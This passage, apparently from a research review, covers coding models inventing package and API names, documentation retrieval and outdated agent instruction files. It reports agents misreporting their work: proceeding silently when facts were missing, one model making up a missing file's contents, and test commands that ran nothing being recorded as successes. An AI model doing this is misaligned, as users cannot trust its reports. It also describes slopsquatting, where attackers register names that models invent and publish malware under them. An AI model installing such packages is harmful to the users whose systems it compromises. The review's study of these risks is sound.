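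The missing packages show almost no sign of staleness. Spracklen and colleagues had expected many of them to have once existed, and found 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. Only 133 of these were among the 76,489 different names that the models had apparently invented for Python. However, this count would miss most stale recommendations, because developers usually leave abandoned packages on the registry, and a model that recommends one is out of date but has not invented anything.

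Other errors fit neither cause. About 8.7 percent of the names invented for Python were real JavaScript packages, which suggests that models sometimes confuse the two languages. Some of this overlap must be chance, since npm has millions of names. Training data also doesn't fully explain why models accept made-up names in a user's request, because rephrasing the request seems to change how often they do.

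Models may also have some knowledge that they fail to use. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75 percent of the time, and they could often reject a name they had recommended themselves.

### What happens when someone registers the name

Trying to install a package that a model invented usually just fails. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and installing a package can run its code immediately. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone finds a name that models often invent, publishes malware under it and waits for users to install it on a model's advice. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of `securehashlib`, an invented package for protecting passwords that an attacker could register and use to steal those passwords.

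People do install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the name `huggingface-cli`, which models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that by July 2026 researchers had used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

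A confidential list of the names shared by all the models went online by mistake on April 30, 2026 and stayed there for six months, which let Churilov measure how often people register invented names. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1 percent of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a very large one, such as a rise from 1 to about 10 percent.

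At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, which npm removed. The one from the published list was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so some of them may also have contained malware. Once someone has registered an invented name, a check that the package exists will pass. Any training method that uses the registry to teach a model which names are false would also label that name as real.

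The five models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had used for malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed those packages. The models may have learned the names from text about the attacks, or they may have generated them independently, since attackers often choose names that closely resemble those of real packages, and models often guess similar names.

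## Giving the model current documentation

A programmer who is unsure of a function's name or parameters can look them up. Retrieval lets a model do much the same by adding documentation to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. If the documentation is accurate, this could help both when the training data has little about an API and when the API has changed since training. But the search has to find the right entry, and the model has to follow it.

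### From a draft call to a new answer

Most of a programming prompt has little to do with the one function it calls for, so Jain and colleagues, who built CloudAPIBench, used the model's own first attempt as the search query. The model writes a draft call without help, and a program extracts the words in the call's name and compares them with an index of AWS and Azure functions. The program then adds the best match to the start of the original prompt, and the model writes the call again.

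Suppose a task requires `delete_blobs`, an Azure function that deletes stored files, and the model drafts a call to `remove_blobs`. The name is wrong, but it shares the word "blobs" with the right one, so the search can still find the function's documentation entry. The new prompt then gives the model the function's real name, its required parameter, `blobs`, and optional ones such as `delete_snapshots`. However, the model has to run twice, which may be too slow for suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

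### What the entry has to contain

The researchers first tested which parts of the documentation were useful. They used the small model StarCoder2-3B and made sure the search always found the right entry. The table shows the results for all 622 tasks.

| Text added to the prompt | Average length (tokens) | Valid calls (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80 |
| Name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Description | 79 | 53.22 |
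| Specification | 53 | 86.82 |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75 |

The specification consists of the function's name and its required and optional parameters. The name alone added 11 points, and the parameters added another 34. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a model tested on NovelAPIBench often passed the wrong arguments until the prompt described the parameters. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the specification but added less than two points. It may also help a model choose suitable argument values, which this test does not check.

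*LibEvoBench* reports that adding a description of the required function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points in models from 2025 and 2026. This is weaker evidence for retrieval than it seems, because the models were completing real code that often left open what the programmer wanted to do next, and the description supplied that information. CloudAPIBench's tasks already include a comment explaining what the call should do, which may be why the official description helped so little there. Adding the library version as well produced no measurable gain in *LibEvoBench*. A version number doesn't describe what changed, though it can help a search program choose the right documentation.

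### When the search finds the wrong entry

The 86.82 percent is close to a best case, because a real search sometimes returns the wrong entry. To measure the effect, Jain and colleagues controlled how often the search succeeded. When it found the right entry half the time, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls to rare functions rose from 11.61 to 46.07 percent, but those to common functions fell from 84.39 to 67.32 percent. The model made 92 more valid calls to rare functions and 35 fewer to common ones.

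The model could already use most of the common functions correctly, so a correct entry helped little and a wrong one could cause errors. For these functions, the search had to return the correct entry more than 80 percent of the time to match the model's performance without documentation. Even a poor search helped with rare functions, because the model did poorly on them without documentation. Adding two or more entries instead of one recovered part of the loss on common functions.

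A success rate of 50 percent is plausible, since the search that Misra and colleagues used for GitChameleon 2.0 also found only about half of the relevant documents. But the CloudAPIBench experiment set the same rate for all functions, which is less realistic. A real search would probably find the right entry for a common function, because the model's draft of the call is usually correct. It would probably fail more often for rare functions, because drafts of those calls are more often far from the right name. Both the loss on common functions and the gain on rare ones would therefore probably be smaller.

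GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, was affected more than StarCoder2-3B. With the same search, its rate of valid calls fell from 93.66 to 54.63 percent for common functions and from 78.67 to 53.33 percent for moderately common ones, but rose from 38.58 to 47.94 percent for rare ones. All three results are close to the search's own 50 percent success rate. The model seems to have used whichever function the entry described, even when it would have chosen a better one without the entry. Retrieval can correct outdated knowledge only if the model follows the prompt over its training, but this also makes a wrong entry more harmful.

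### Retrieving only when the model needs help

One way to limit the damage is to keep the draft if it is probably right. The simplest check is whether the drafted function exists in the index. If it does, the program accepts the draft; otherwise, it retrieves documentation. With StarCoder2-3B and the search that was right half the time, this check brought the rate of valid calls to common functions back up to 85.37 percent, slightly above the rate without documentation.

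Compared with constant retrieval, this rule hardly changed the average across all tasks, at 54.98 percent compared with 54.50, but the result for rare functions fell from 46.07 to 35.96 percent. The lookup doesn't catch drafts that call a real function unsuited to the task or pass the wrong arguments to the right function.

The other check uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the function's name. Suppose a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. The average, 0.78, hides the doubtful token, so the researchers used the lowest value, 0.40. They ignored the arguments, because a low probability there may only mean that several values are valid. For StarCoder2-3B, the best balance came from retrieving documentation when the lowest probability was below about 0.7 to 0.8.

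The researchers then combined the two checks, retrieving documentation if the drafted name was missing from the index or had a lowest probability below 0.8. The table shows the percentage of valid calls across all tasks, again with a search that was correct half the time.

| Model | No documentation | Always retrieve | Retrieve selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.95 | 53.86 | 63.34 |
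| StarCoder2-15B | 53.70 | 58.36 | 63.34 |
| Granite-Code-20B | 59.49 | 57.40 | 66.40 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 61.58 | 60.29 | 69.61 |
| GPT-4o | 66.40 | 51.45 | 74.60 |

Constant retrieval lowered the scores of the three models that did best without documentation, while selective retrieval raised every score by 7 to 16 points. For GPT-4o, the checks triggered retrieval on 3 percent of the tasks with common functions and 51 percent of those with rare ones. Those three models also scored higher on rare functions with selective retrieval than with constant retrieval, probably because selective retrieval left their correct guesses unchanged.

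These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exact gains depend on the search. The checks also work much better for sparse coverage than for staleness, because a model may still assign a high probability to an old name it learned well. The index lookup will catch that name only if the developers have removed it and the index covers the version the user has installed. If they kept the name but changed a parameter, the draft can pass both checks and still fail.

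### When the documentation contradicts what the model learned

Documentation for a changed function has to override what the model already knows about it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, from April 2026, tested it on 270 API updates from the release notes of widely used Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and JAX. SciPy, a scientific computing library, supplied 118 of them.

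The libraries' developers published all of these updates after December 2023, and the researchers deliberately chose models with earlier training cutoffs. The 11 models were three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini. None is close to the best models of late 2026.

Each prompt asked for a short program demonstrating the updated API. Baseline prompts included a description of the change, such as a notice that one function had replaced another. Prompts in the other condition also included the documentation, with the signature, parameter descriptions and any usage examples. The baseline therefore measures how well a model can act on a brief notice, not what it would write without help.

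The study used two measures:

API adoption rate = programs that at least partly adopt the update / all programs

executable rate = adopting programs that run without error / programs that at least partly adopt the update

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 80 of them attempt to use the new API, and 40 of those run. Its adoption rate is 80 percent and its executable rate, measured among those 80, is 50 percent, so 40 percent of all its programs both adopt the update and run. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged adoption and agreed with human reviewers on 91.4 percent of 1,000 programs. The researchers measured the executable rate by running each program with the library version that introduced the change, though a program that ran could still give a wrong result.

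Full documentation raised the average adoption rate from 74.64 to 92.87 percent and the average executable rate from 42.55 to 66.36 percent. Across all attempts, the share of programs that both adopted the update and ran rose from about 34 to 58 percent. The table gives the averages for each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Updates | Adopted, notice only | Adopted, full documentation | Ran, notice only | Ran, full documentation |
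|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 45 | 59.2 | 94.8 | 45.7 | 77.2 |
| Modified | 128 | 76.9 | 87.1 | 44.4 | 58.2 |
| Newly added | 97 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 37.5 | 63.7 |

### Why modified APIs were hardest

With full documentation, both rates were lowest for modified APIs. When developers replace a function, the new name is a clear sign that the old code no longer applies, but a modification may affect only one parameter. Suppose the developers of the made-up tide library change `tidebook.height(port, time)` to `tidebook.height(station, time)`. The model has to replace one word in a call that is otherwise the same as in training.

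Deprecations had another advantage, because the models may already have known many of the replacements. The researchers counted 27 of the 45 cases as involving APIs from before December 2023. The adoption test was also easier to pass for deprecations, since a program only had to attempt to call the replacement function. For a modified API, the program had to reflect the change itself.

Adding documentation lowered the executable rate on modified APIs for two models, from 77.7 to 70.2 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 41.9 to 14.3 percent for CodeLlama-13B. The smaller and larger CodeLlama models both improved, so CodeLlama-13B's drop is probably peculiar to that model. Without it, the average executable rate for modified APIs would have been about 63 percent, close to the rate for new ones. Conflict with the models' older knowledge may therefore affect execution less than the table suggests.

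Larger models generally adopted more of the updates, but their code was not consistently more likely to run. Among the DeepSeek-Coder models, adoption of modified APIs rose from 72 percent for the smallest model to 91 percent for the largest, but the middle-sized model had the highest share of code that ran.

### What self-checking added

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they asked the models to reason about the documentation before writing code, which raised the average executable rate by only 1.5 points. In the second, they also asked the models to check their code for old functions, missing parameters, invented arguments and invalid Python, and to rewrite it if they found any. The models checked the code by reading it, without running it.

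Self-checking raised the average executable rate by another six points, to about 74 percent. Together, the two changes raised it by 7.5 percentage points, which the study reports as a relative gain of 11.33 percent. Adoption hardly changed, since most programs already attempted the update.

The gains varied widely between models. For newly added APIs, the four models derived from DeepSeek-R1 improved from an average of 44 to 71 percent with both changes, while the other seven gained about two points. For modified APIs, almost half of the average gain came from CodeLlama-13B, which recovered from 14.3 to 64.2 percent. Self-checking seems to have mainly helped models that had been making unusually many mistakes.

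### How the remaining failures divide

After both changes to the prompt, 195 programs still did not adopt the update. Of these, 173 involved modified APIs, and the two smallest models wrote 79 of those. Another 19 involved new APIs, and only 3 involved deprecations.

The most common failure was ignoring the update, which accounted for 42.1 percent of the 195 cases. Using only the old API and mixing old and new calls were less common. In one example, the prompt documented `numpy.unique_values`, a function added in NumPy 2.0.0, but GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. In 12 of the 19 failures with new APIs, the model invented a function even though the prompt described a real one.

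Another 781 programs adopted the update but failed to run. The researchers also used GPT-5 mini to classify these failures, and it attributed 26.6 percent to wrong parameters and about 16 percent to false assumptions about what the function does, such as the kind of value it returns. Almost half (47.9 percent) were unrelated to the update, such as ordinary syntax errors. Better documentation cannot prevent these failures, and stronger models probably produce fewer of them.

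One of the study's examples shows how hard the classification can be. GPT-4o mini wrote a program using SciPy's `cubature` function, which calculates integrals, and set the `rule` parameter to `genz-malek`. The study describes this as an invented rule, but the function's documentation lists a rule called `genz-malik`, so the model misspelled a real name by one letter.

The rest of the program is almost identical to the first example on that page, which works without a `rule` setting. If the model's prompt included the current text, the model copied a working example and broke it by adding an option. Correcting the spelling would not have fixed the program. According to a comment in SciPy's source code, this method applies only to integrals in two or more dimensions, and the example's integral is one-dimensional. The documentation page does not mention this restriction.

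### Tests in Rust

Rust's compiler checks programs before they can run, so it catches many false calls immediately. *RustEvo^2* (2025) tested models on 588 tasks involving changes to Rust's standard library and 15 popular packages. Five models solved an average of 34.9 percent of the tasks without API information, 48.4 percent with retrieved documentation, and 57.7 percent when given the right information directly. Retrieval provided about 60 percent of the gain from having the right information. GPT-4o mini summarized the retrieved documentation, and its summaries may have left out details that the models needed.

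The paper presents these as results for APIs released after the models' cutoffs, but the figures for when models were given the information directly are identical to their scores on the whole benchmark. In a separate comparison, which included three of the same models, scores were lower for APIs that were new to the models.

| Released | Without information | With information | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
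| Before the cutoffs | 56.1 | 70.9 | 14.8 |
| After the cutoffs | 32.5 | 41.4 | 8.9 |

Documentation helped less with the newer APIs than with the older ones. Even with documentation, the models did worse on the newer APIs than they did on the older ones without it. This is discouraging, because models need documentation most for newer APIs. The two sets contain different tasks, though, and the tasks for the newer APIs may be harder.

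Some changes in the benchmark were harder for models to handle than others, even when the prompt included the right information. The ten models tested solved 65.8 percent of tasks involving newly stabilized APIs and 58.2 percent of those involving changed signatures. They solved only 38.0 percent of tasks in which a function's behaviour had changed but its signature had not. As with the modified Python APIs, models were worse at following a change when the call looked familiar.

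The Rust results for deprecations disagree with the Python results. The average in Rust was only 40.4 percent, although individual models ranged from 20.8 to 75.0 percent. The Rust tests required the whole program to behave correctly, whereas the Python study checked only whether it ran, so the ranking of different kinds of change may depend on how researchers measure success.

### Documentation tools for newer agents

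Newer systems can look up documentation while they work. Coding agents, for example, are models that can read files, run commands and often search the web over many steps. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) describes a server that provides documentation for a solver, a program that finds workable schedules. The developers built it because agents invented functions, mixed up arguments and used features that belong to similar libraries. The agent loads only the entries it needs and can also consult 23 solved examples.

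*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo et al., 2026) measured the effect of a similar tool, Context7, which retrieves current library documentation. The researchers work at Amazon and were testing their own system, EvalAgent, which uses Context7 and writes programs for evaluating other AI agents. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers gave EvalAgent 40 assignments, covering 20 agents with two sets of instructions each. A program succeeded only if it ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt.

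With Claude Sonnet 4.5, EvalAgent succeeded on 8 of 40 assignments (20.0 percent) without Context7 and 26 (65.0 percent) with it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 19 (47.5 percent) without Context7 and 25 (62.5 percent) with it. The difference for Haiku could be due to chance.

Sonnet's large gain is weak evidence of how much documentation would help with other libraries. Without Context7, the programs used incorrect names for the language models they were supposed to call. The assignments repeatedly needed the same few facts, so correcting those facts could fix many assignments at once. The test does show that one missing fact can cause widespread failures.

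Access to up-to-date documentation also did not ensure that Sonnet retrieved or used every requirement in it. DeepEval, the evaluation library that the programs used, runs measurements asynchronously by default, so a program can start one task before another finishes. This requires a method called `a_measure`, but Sonnet wrote only the ordinary `measure` method. The missing method caused 9 of its 14 remaining failures.

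*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (November 2026) tests this approach on more specialized software. Lint checks are small programs that search an app's code for particular problems. Supplying the API reference multiplied the odds that a generated check would compile by 2.88. A check with an even chance of compiling without the reference would have a 74 percent chance with it. Among the checks that compiled, documentation made no difference to how many passed their tests.

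This fits what an API reference contains. It can supply the name and parameters a program needs to compile, but it may not explain how to detect the problem the user describes. Weaker models benefited most, so averages from older models may overstate how much the best current models gain.

### Whether agents look anything up

Most of these experiments put documentation in the prompt or directed the model to a tool, but in ordinary work an agent often has to decide when to consult documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined records of 557 real coding sessions, 380 of them with Claude Code. Of the 94,813 recorded events, 3,033 involved documentation files, and 56.7 percent of the sessions included at least one such event.

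API references accounted for only 40 of these events, or 1.3 percent. Many of the events involved writing documentation, but API references made up only 2.3 percent even of the events in which agents read or searched it. Instruction files written for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, and the agents' own plans and notes together accounted for 60.5 percent of all documentation events.

After 2,034 failures, such as failed tests or tool errors, agents read documentation first in only 5.4 percent of cases. They first read code in 31.0 percent and repeated the same action in 19.9 percent. Documentation may have been more effective than the alternatives, but the outcome was clear in only 11 of the cases where agents read it first, too few for a comparison.

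However, the 1.3 percent doesn't measure how often agents look up an API, because the study could track only documentation files in the project's own folders. It could not track agents reading websites or docstrings, the descriptions that developers write inside the code. Most projects don't keep copies of the API references for the libraries they use, so agents would usually find those references on websites or in docstrings. An agent that reads a library's installed code may also see the current signature without opening a documentation file.

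Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, recorded visits to a documentation website. In February and March 2026, nine coding agents were given a web address and told to get the documentation from it, and all nine fetched the page. Five made a single request, while the others made two to four. None opened `llms.txt`, a file some websites provide to direct AI systems to useful pages.

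Only two of the nine agents, Aider and OpenCode, used a full browser that could run the scripts on a web page. The other seven would probably miss any documentation that appears only after those scripts run, although the test page did not depend on them. Because the instruction told the agents what to fetch, the experiment shows they can read a documentation website but does not measure how often they choose to.

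Agents seem able to use documentation once they have it. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) reports consistent gains when agents could read a project's documentation as well as its code. The researchers wrote questions that required information found only in the documentation, so the gains don't show how often agents need it in ordinary work.

Some evidence suggests that models don't look things up often enough. Without Context7, EvalAgent could still search the web, but it succeeded on only 8 of 40 assignments with Sonnet 4.5.

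*LibEvoBench* suggests this is because a model looks for documentation when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and a changed API may leave no gap it can notice. If the model remembers a call that still runs in the user's version, it may have neither doubt nor an error message to prompt a search. An invented function is more likely to cause an error that leads the model to look for the right one.

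Developers could require a lookup whenever a program uses a recently changed library, instead of relying on the model's uncertainty to trigger one. EvalAgent's instructions include a similar rule to validate library APIs before using them. Such a rule would fit naturally in the instruction files that agents already read, but Gao and Chen cite mixed evidence on whether these files improve agents' work.

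## When the documentation given is incomplete, wrong or out of date

A model that follows faulty documentation can fabricate a claim about an API function, even one it would otherwise have called correctly. Programmers often complain about such faults, but their complaints don't show how models respond, so researchers have damaged documentation on purpose and given coding agents real instructions that had gone out of date.

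### Seven ways to damage a page

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses four Python libraries that are less common in public code: Polars for data analysis, GeoPandas for geographic data, Ibis for querying databases and Ivy for machine learning. Fewer than 100,000 files on GitHub import each of them, while more than five million import pandas.

The researchers made one task for each of 1,017 APIs. They took a code example from the official documentation and removed the line that called the function. The prompt contained the lines before the call and the program's expected output, but no description of the function. A model passed if its replacement line produced the same output.

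Each documentation page consisted of a list of parameters, one code example, and a description that began with the function's signature. Without documentation, the four models, all from 2024, passed an average of 18 to 41 percent of the tasks, depending on the library. When a search program added the five best-matching pages to the prompt, the averages rose to between 57 and 76 percent. On Ibis, for instance, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed 23 percent without documentation, 67 percent with the five pages, and 88 percent with only the right page.

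Chen and colleagues then altered the pages in seven ways. Three of the changes each deleted one of the three parts. The other four added the prefix `func_` to the function's name, replaced the name with a synonym, added a nonexistent parameter, and renamed the real parameters. They changed names separately in the text and in the example, which made nine comparisons. The libraries stayed the same, so a model that copied a false name wrote a call that failed.

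The table shows the percentage change in the number of tasks passed, averaged across the four libraries.

| Damage to the pages | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example deleted | −58 | −68 | −75 | −67 |
| Parameter list deleted | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Description deleted | 0 | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| Prefix added to the name in the text | −3 | −3 | −8 | −3 |
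| Prefix added to the name in the example | −5 | −37 | −13 | −37 |
| Synonym for the name in the text | −11 | −14 | −12 | −7 |
| Synonym for the name in the example | −5 | −3 | −8 | −13 |
| False parameter added | −2 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Parameters renamed | −13 | −14 | −10 | −5 |

Deleting the example did by far the most harm. A false name in the example could also do serious harm. When the example used a name such as `ivy.func_add`, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Qwen model lost 37 percent of their passes, although the text on the same page gave the correct name, `ivy.add`. The larger Qwen model lost only 5 percent.

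False parameters did less damage, partly because Python often lets a program pass values by position. If the documentation wrongly calls a function's parameters `array1` and `array2`, `ivy.add(x, y)` still works. A call fails only if the model writes out the false names.

A page that is out of date throughout would probably do more harm than these results suggest. Whenever the researchers inserted a false name or parameter, they left another part of the page correct, so the model had some evidence of the right answer. Suppose the developers of the made-up tide library rename `tidebook.height` to `tidebook.level` but forget to update its page. The description, parameter list and example would all use the old name, so nothing on the page would suggest a problem.

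The researchers repeated the tests on 139 pandas functions. The models lost an average of 5 to 10 percent of their passes across all the kinds of damage, compared with 11 to 16 percent on the less common libraries. GPT-4o mini's loss from the false prefix in the example fell from 37 percent to 1 percent. A model that can already use a function correctly can apparently do so despite an error in its documentation, so these errors do more harm when the model relies more heavily on the documentation.

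Published documentation can also contain names that nobody has registered. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed references in `llms.txt` files on 120 domains. The researchers published harmless packages under a few of the names, and coding agents at several large companies installed them, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026).

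### How much of the loss came from the search

Deleting the examples made the right page harder to find as well as harder to use. The best search method in the study was BM25, which ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. When the pages kept their examples, BM25 placed the right page in the top five for 72 to 94 percent of the tasks, depending on the library and the damage to the pages. Without the examples, none of the three search methods did so for more than 33 percent.

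For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, deleting the examples lowered the pass rate from 66–82 percent, depending on the library, to 22–39 percent. When the researchers skipped the search and supplied the right page, the same deletion lowered the pass rate from 79–90 percent to 56–84 percent. Judging by the ends of these ranges, the loss was about 43 points with the search and 6 to 23 points without it. Most of the loss with the search seems to have occurred because the search no longer found the right pages.

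This matters for anyone trying to improve documentation. If a page lacks an example, the model may never see the accurate signature on it.

The search mattered less when Chen and colleagues asked the models to write a whole program from a written request instead of completing unfinished code. In this test, which used only Polars, deleting the examples lowered the average pass rate from 42.7 to 27.7 percent, even though the search found the right page slightly more often without them. The models therefore needed the examples to write the code.

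### When the page already contained the answer

All of these results overstate the value of examples, because the researchers made each task from the example code on the corresponding documentation page. A model given the right page could copy the missing line. Search was also easier in the completion tasks, since the query included lines that appeared word for word on that page. The researchers chose this setup to measure the most that documentation could help.

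For a more realistic test, they used 133 Ivy functions that had several examples and gave the model an example whose output differed from the task's. They always supplied the right page. They also added a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons through a problem before answering. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | No documentation | Full page | Example deleted | Example only |
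|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.64 | 83.46 | 84.21 | 77.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.61 | 78.95 | 82.71 | 74.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.60 | 69.17 | 79.70 | 61.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.36 | 66.17 | 78.20 | 62.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.89 | 84.96 | 83.46 | 74.44 |

Four of the five models now passed more tasks when the example was deleted. The two weakest coding models passed 14 and 16 more, and GPT-4o mini passed five more. The two 32-billion-parameter models' results changed by only one or two tasks out of 133, too few to show an effect in either direction.

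The models often copied details from the example that did not suit the task. In one case, the correct call was `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied `'VALID'` from the page's only example. It also passed `strides` by name, although the description showed that the function accepts it only by position. When the researchers added four more examples, two with `'SAME'` and two with `'VALID'`, the model corrected both mistakes.

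Only the `strides` mistake is a fabricated API claim, since `'VALID'` is a real setting that was wrong for this task. A single accurate example can therefore lead a model to write the wrong code without making a false claim about the API.

Ivy's functions closely resemble those in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so models may need examples less for Ivy than for a library with an unfamiliar design. In the main tests, deleting examples did less harm on Ivy than on the other three libraries.

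### Why CloudAPIBench favoured specifications

These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found that a function's name and parameters provided nearly all the benefit of documentation on CloudAPIBench. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team removed. Chen and colleagues included the signature in the description, so the model still had the parameter names when they deleted either the description or the parameter list. Only in the test with just an example did they remove the whole specification while keeping another part of the page.

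The tasks also differed. CloudAPIBench states the function's purpose and checks only whether the call fits the signature, so a specification is enough to pass. The tasks from the less common libraries required correct output, so the model also had to choose suitable values, which the example in the documentation usually contained.

The two studies' results were largely consistent once the example no longer contained the answer. All five models passed more of the 133 tasks with the description and parameter list than with the example alone, and the difference ranged from 7 to 18 percentage points. An accurate signature is probably the most important part of a documentation page for avoiding fabricated API claims. Examples matter more when the task also depends on how to use the function.

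### What agents do when a fact is missing

An incomplete page may leave out something that the model can't work out from the rest. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, using small programs made of eight groups of files. Each group needed an arbitrary number stored in a separate file and accounted for four of the 32 tests. When they gave coding agents the programs with some of the numbers withheld, each missing number led to exactly four failed tests in the median run.

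The agents usually continued when they lacked a number. In only 17 of the 46 runs with all eight numbers missing did they report that they could not proceed. Claude Opus reported this in all eight of its runs, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in none. In three of its eight runs, Claude Haiku created a missing file and made up the contents.

These failures show that an agent may fill a gap in the documentation without telling the user. A wrong parameter in the finished code could therefore come from an omission, even if everything the agent read was true. The failures don't show how often an agent would get an undocumented function name wrong, because most function names are easier to guess than an arbitrary number.

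### Outdated instructions that agents always read

Many projects now include files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents load at the start of every session. Developers use them to record test commands, the location of important code, library versions and coding conventions. Agents don't have to search for these files as they would for a documentation page, so an outdated line can affect any task.

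*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an example from the software company Supabase. Its developers moved a web application to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces, but for 13 days afterwards an instruction file for agents still listed React 18 and included an instruction to avoid code written for React 19. An agent that followed the file could write outdated code even if its training data covered React 19 well.

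It isn't clear how common such errors are. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) applied DOCER, the detector that Tan and colleagues built for README files, to 612 instruction files from 356 projects. They looked for names that were in a project's code when developers first added the instruction file but had since disappeared. DOCER flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27 percent), and at least one reference in 23.0 percent of the projects.

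One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged only 32 to be outdated. Another 12 were false alarms, such as ordinary words that had once appeared in the code, and six were unclear. One of the outdated references was in the SmartyStreets Python library, whose `CLAUDE.md` still mentioned `send_risk_lookup`, a method the library no longer had.

The true share of affected projects could still be higher than 23 percent, because the method missed names that developers added in later edits to the file. As with README files, it also missed any change that left a name in place. Treude and Baltes describe their figure as evidence that existing tools can find these errors, not as a precise estimate of how common they are.

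### A test command that ran no tests

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents receive an outdated line from an instruction file. They found three such lines in active projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, another explained how to add a component in a folder that had moved, and the third gave the former location of some code.

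The researchers gave agents 22 bug-fixing tasks. The agents worked with the outdated line, a corrected version, or no line, while everything else stayed the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated each task five to seven times in each condition, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the outdated location.

| Instruction | Line left outdated | Line corrected | Line removed |
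|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed an outdated line when the task required what it described. They had to run tests after every fix, so they almost always needed the test command. No task required the file in the outdated code location, and no agent looked for it there. The agents followed the procedure only some of the time, because it mattered mainly when the bug report was vague about where to look.

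Removing the outdated procedure did not fully solve the problem, since agents in 20 runs guessed the old folder from the project's structure. An agent can therefore make the same false claim even after the text containing it is removed, if the old name still looks plausible.

The failed test command was easy to mistake for a success. It ran the testing program pytest on `tests/ifds`, but the project's developers had moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`, so pytest found nothing to run and ended with an error. However, the agents had joined the command to another, usually `tail`, which displays only the last lines of the output. By default, the system reports whether the last command in such a chain succeeded. That command did succeed, so Claude Code, the software running the agents, recorded a success.

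In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call to the old folder ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as errors. With Sonnet, the output stated that no tests had run, but in 19 of its 40 runs the first check of the finished fix still ran no tests. Haiku often hid the error message as well. The `pipefail` setting makes the system report a failure anywhere in a chain of commands, but the researchers did not test whether it would have helped the agents.

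The agents nearly always recovered, usually by searching the project for the new location. They fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with an outdated line and 240 of 244 with the corrected one. The outdated line mainly caused extra work. When the line gave the test command, Sonnet used a median of 7.8 steps if it was outdated and 5.8 if it was correct, though this difference is uncertain and the researchers could not detect one for Haiku. Removing the line did not save steps, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

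No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated location, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and none of those reports suggested correcting the line. Leaving the file alone may have been reasonable, since the users had asked only for a bug fix, but the next agent would still receive the same false instruction.

### When instructions and code disagree

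A command that refers to a missing folder produces an error the agent can notice, but code that follows an outdated convention may still run. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages while the code used Python's logging tools. Other projects reversed the two, so a model's general preference for one convention could not explain the results.

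Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. Their new code followed the instruction file in 90.1 percent of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, so noticing that two sources disagree is evidently not enough for an agent to choose the current one.

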